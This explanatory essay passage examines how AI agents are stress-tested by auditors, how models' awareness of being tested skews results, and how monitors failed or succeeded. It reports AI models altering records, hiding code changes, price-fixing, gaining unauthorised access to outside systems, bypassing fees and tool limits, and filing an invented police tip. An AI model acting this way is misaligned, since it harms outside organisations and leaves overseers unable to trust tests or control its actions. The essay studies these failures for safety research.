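4. Researchers read the transcripts that look most worrying.

Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report lists the same materials in its contents: seed instructions, prompts for the auditor and the judge, and transcripts.

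The auditor steers the model towards misbehaviour, much as adaptive stress testing steers simulated aircraft towards a collision. But the stress tests used a traffic model to estimate how likely each encounter was, and an audit has no comparable model of what users will ask. An audit can therefore show that an agent is capable of deceiving someone, but not how often it will do so in daily use.

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of tests somebody built. Anthropic ran a version of Petri on an early copy of Opus 4.5, then tested the final version and found a very similar pattern when comparing the results with those of other Claude models.

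Tests in invented situations have exposed behaviour that checking only the result would miss. In case studies from 2026, Anthropic describes agents that altered records, hid a code change, mislabelled a transcript or coached a person acting on their behalf. In a simulated business, Claude Fable 5 took part in price-fixing, which a test that scored only profits might have rewarded. The model justified the price-fixing to itself, although it had earlier described the practice as unethical.

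In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems during security exercises. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected to the real internet. Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. Anthropic had never tried an exercise that both gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real and had no permitted solution.

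Anthropic has since built a test that combines the two. Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident, took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models. The weakness was easy to find once somebody had thought of the situation. According to Anthropic, building tests that represent a model's behaviour in real use is an open research problem.

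### When the model recognises the test

Unlike the agents that flew the X-62A, a language model can consider whether a missile is simulated, and its reasoning often includes a statement that it is probably in a test.

In a 2025 study set in a simulated workplace, Anthropic found that its model misbehaved more when it stated that the situation was real than when it stated that it was in a test. An audit of such a model would make it look safer than it is. Anthropic later withheld the full results of three extreme scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model showed many clear signs of recognising all of them. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the company as saying that it did not trust the results to represent behaviour in real situations of that kind.

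However, models do not always behave better when they recognise a test. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose changed its success rate substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was correct and in the other when it was false.

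These results can be reconciled if the agent's behaviour depends on what it thinks the tester wants. A model that suspects its ethics are being tested may become more careful, while one that thinks it has been given a puzzle may treat a restriction as part of the puzzle. The security incidents partly fit this explanation, since Mythos 5 repeatedly stated in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated. But that stated belief cannot be the whole explanation, because when Anthropic reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model's behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous.

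*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, examines Anthropic's figures for Claude Mythos 5.2. Investigators using tools that read a model's internal activity found that awareness of being tested had shaped a real choice in 43 per cent of the model's audit transcripts, compared with between 32 and 36 per cent for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic says little or nothing about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

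The complaint is fair, because the direction of the effect matters. Suppose an audit finds misbehaviour in 1 per cent of all transcripts, and awareness shaped a choice in 43 per cent of them. If the model always behaved well in that 43 per cent, the misbehaviour rate in the rest was 1/0.57, or about 1.75 per cent. If the model misbehaved only where it thought it was playing a game, the rate in the rest was zero. The audit result is compatible with both rates, and using them as limits for real use assumes that the unaffected transcripts resemble it.

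### Surprises on live websites

A tester can avoid some of these problems by letting the agent work on the real internet, but its mistakes then have real consequences.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes four kinds of action that nobody had intended. Claude had:

- used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
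- submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have;
- worked around a restriction to reach data behind a fee or an access token;
- used services that shorten web addresses to get around limits in its own tool for fetching pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the security incidents.

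The third kind resembles the airline case, since the agent again found a way past a restriction. In the airline case, however, the customer would have paid for the upgrade and the written policy arguably allowed each step. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that in one of the October cases Claude queried a state agency's database without paying its fee. If the task was simply to find the data, a check of the final answer would have passed the agent. As with a drone's odd turn, surprise alone does not make an action wrong, but here the agent got past a restriction set by an outside organisation that had not agreed to take part in a test.

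Submitting a form can be the right action in a simulation and the wrong one outside it. In a simulated workplace, an agent often completes its task by filling in a form and submitting it. On the live web, somebody receives the form. According to Rijo, one agent used a form to send an invented tip to a police department.

A review of old transcripts, begun in July 2026, found most of the cases. The reviewers started with security tests that should have had no internet access, and later added tests in which Anthropic had deliberately allowed it. The report does not give the number of incidents or of transcripts reviewed, so nobody outside the company can calculate how often Claude does such things.

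Searching the transcripts is difficult. For its September assessment, Anthropic scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million flagged by the scan. The search found no further incidents as severe as the four already known. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed one of those four because it did not include some of the runs with internet access.

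Anthropic has switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that new monitoring software reliably catches this behaviour. The software blocked every case in the October report, but the engineers already knew about those cases. Meanwhile, testers who want an agent to use the web will need imitation websites, which can differ from real ones as the simulated F-16 differed from the aircraft. Poor imitations may also make it easier for a model to recognise that it is being tested.

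Monitors that block actions as they happen are a form of runtime assurance, and Anthropic found that its new ones reliably caught the behaviour seen in the security incidents. Another of its monitors, which reads an agent's reasoning afterwards, missed the most serious incident because that reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated and no real harm was occurring. Porter and colleagues ask for a log of steps, but a language model's log can contain a mistaken or self-serving account, so testers also have to compare it with the evidence that was available to the agent.
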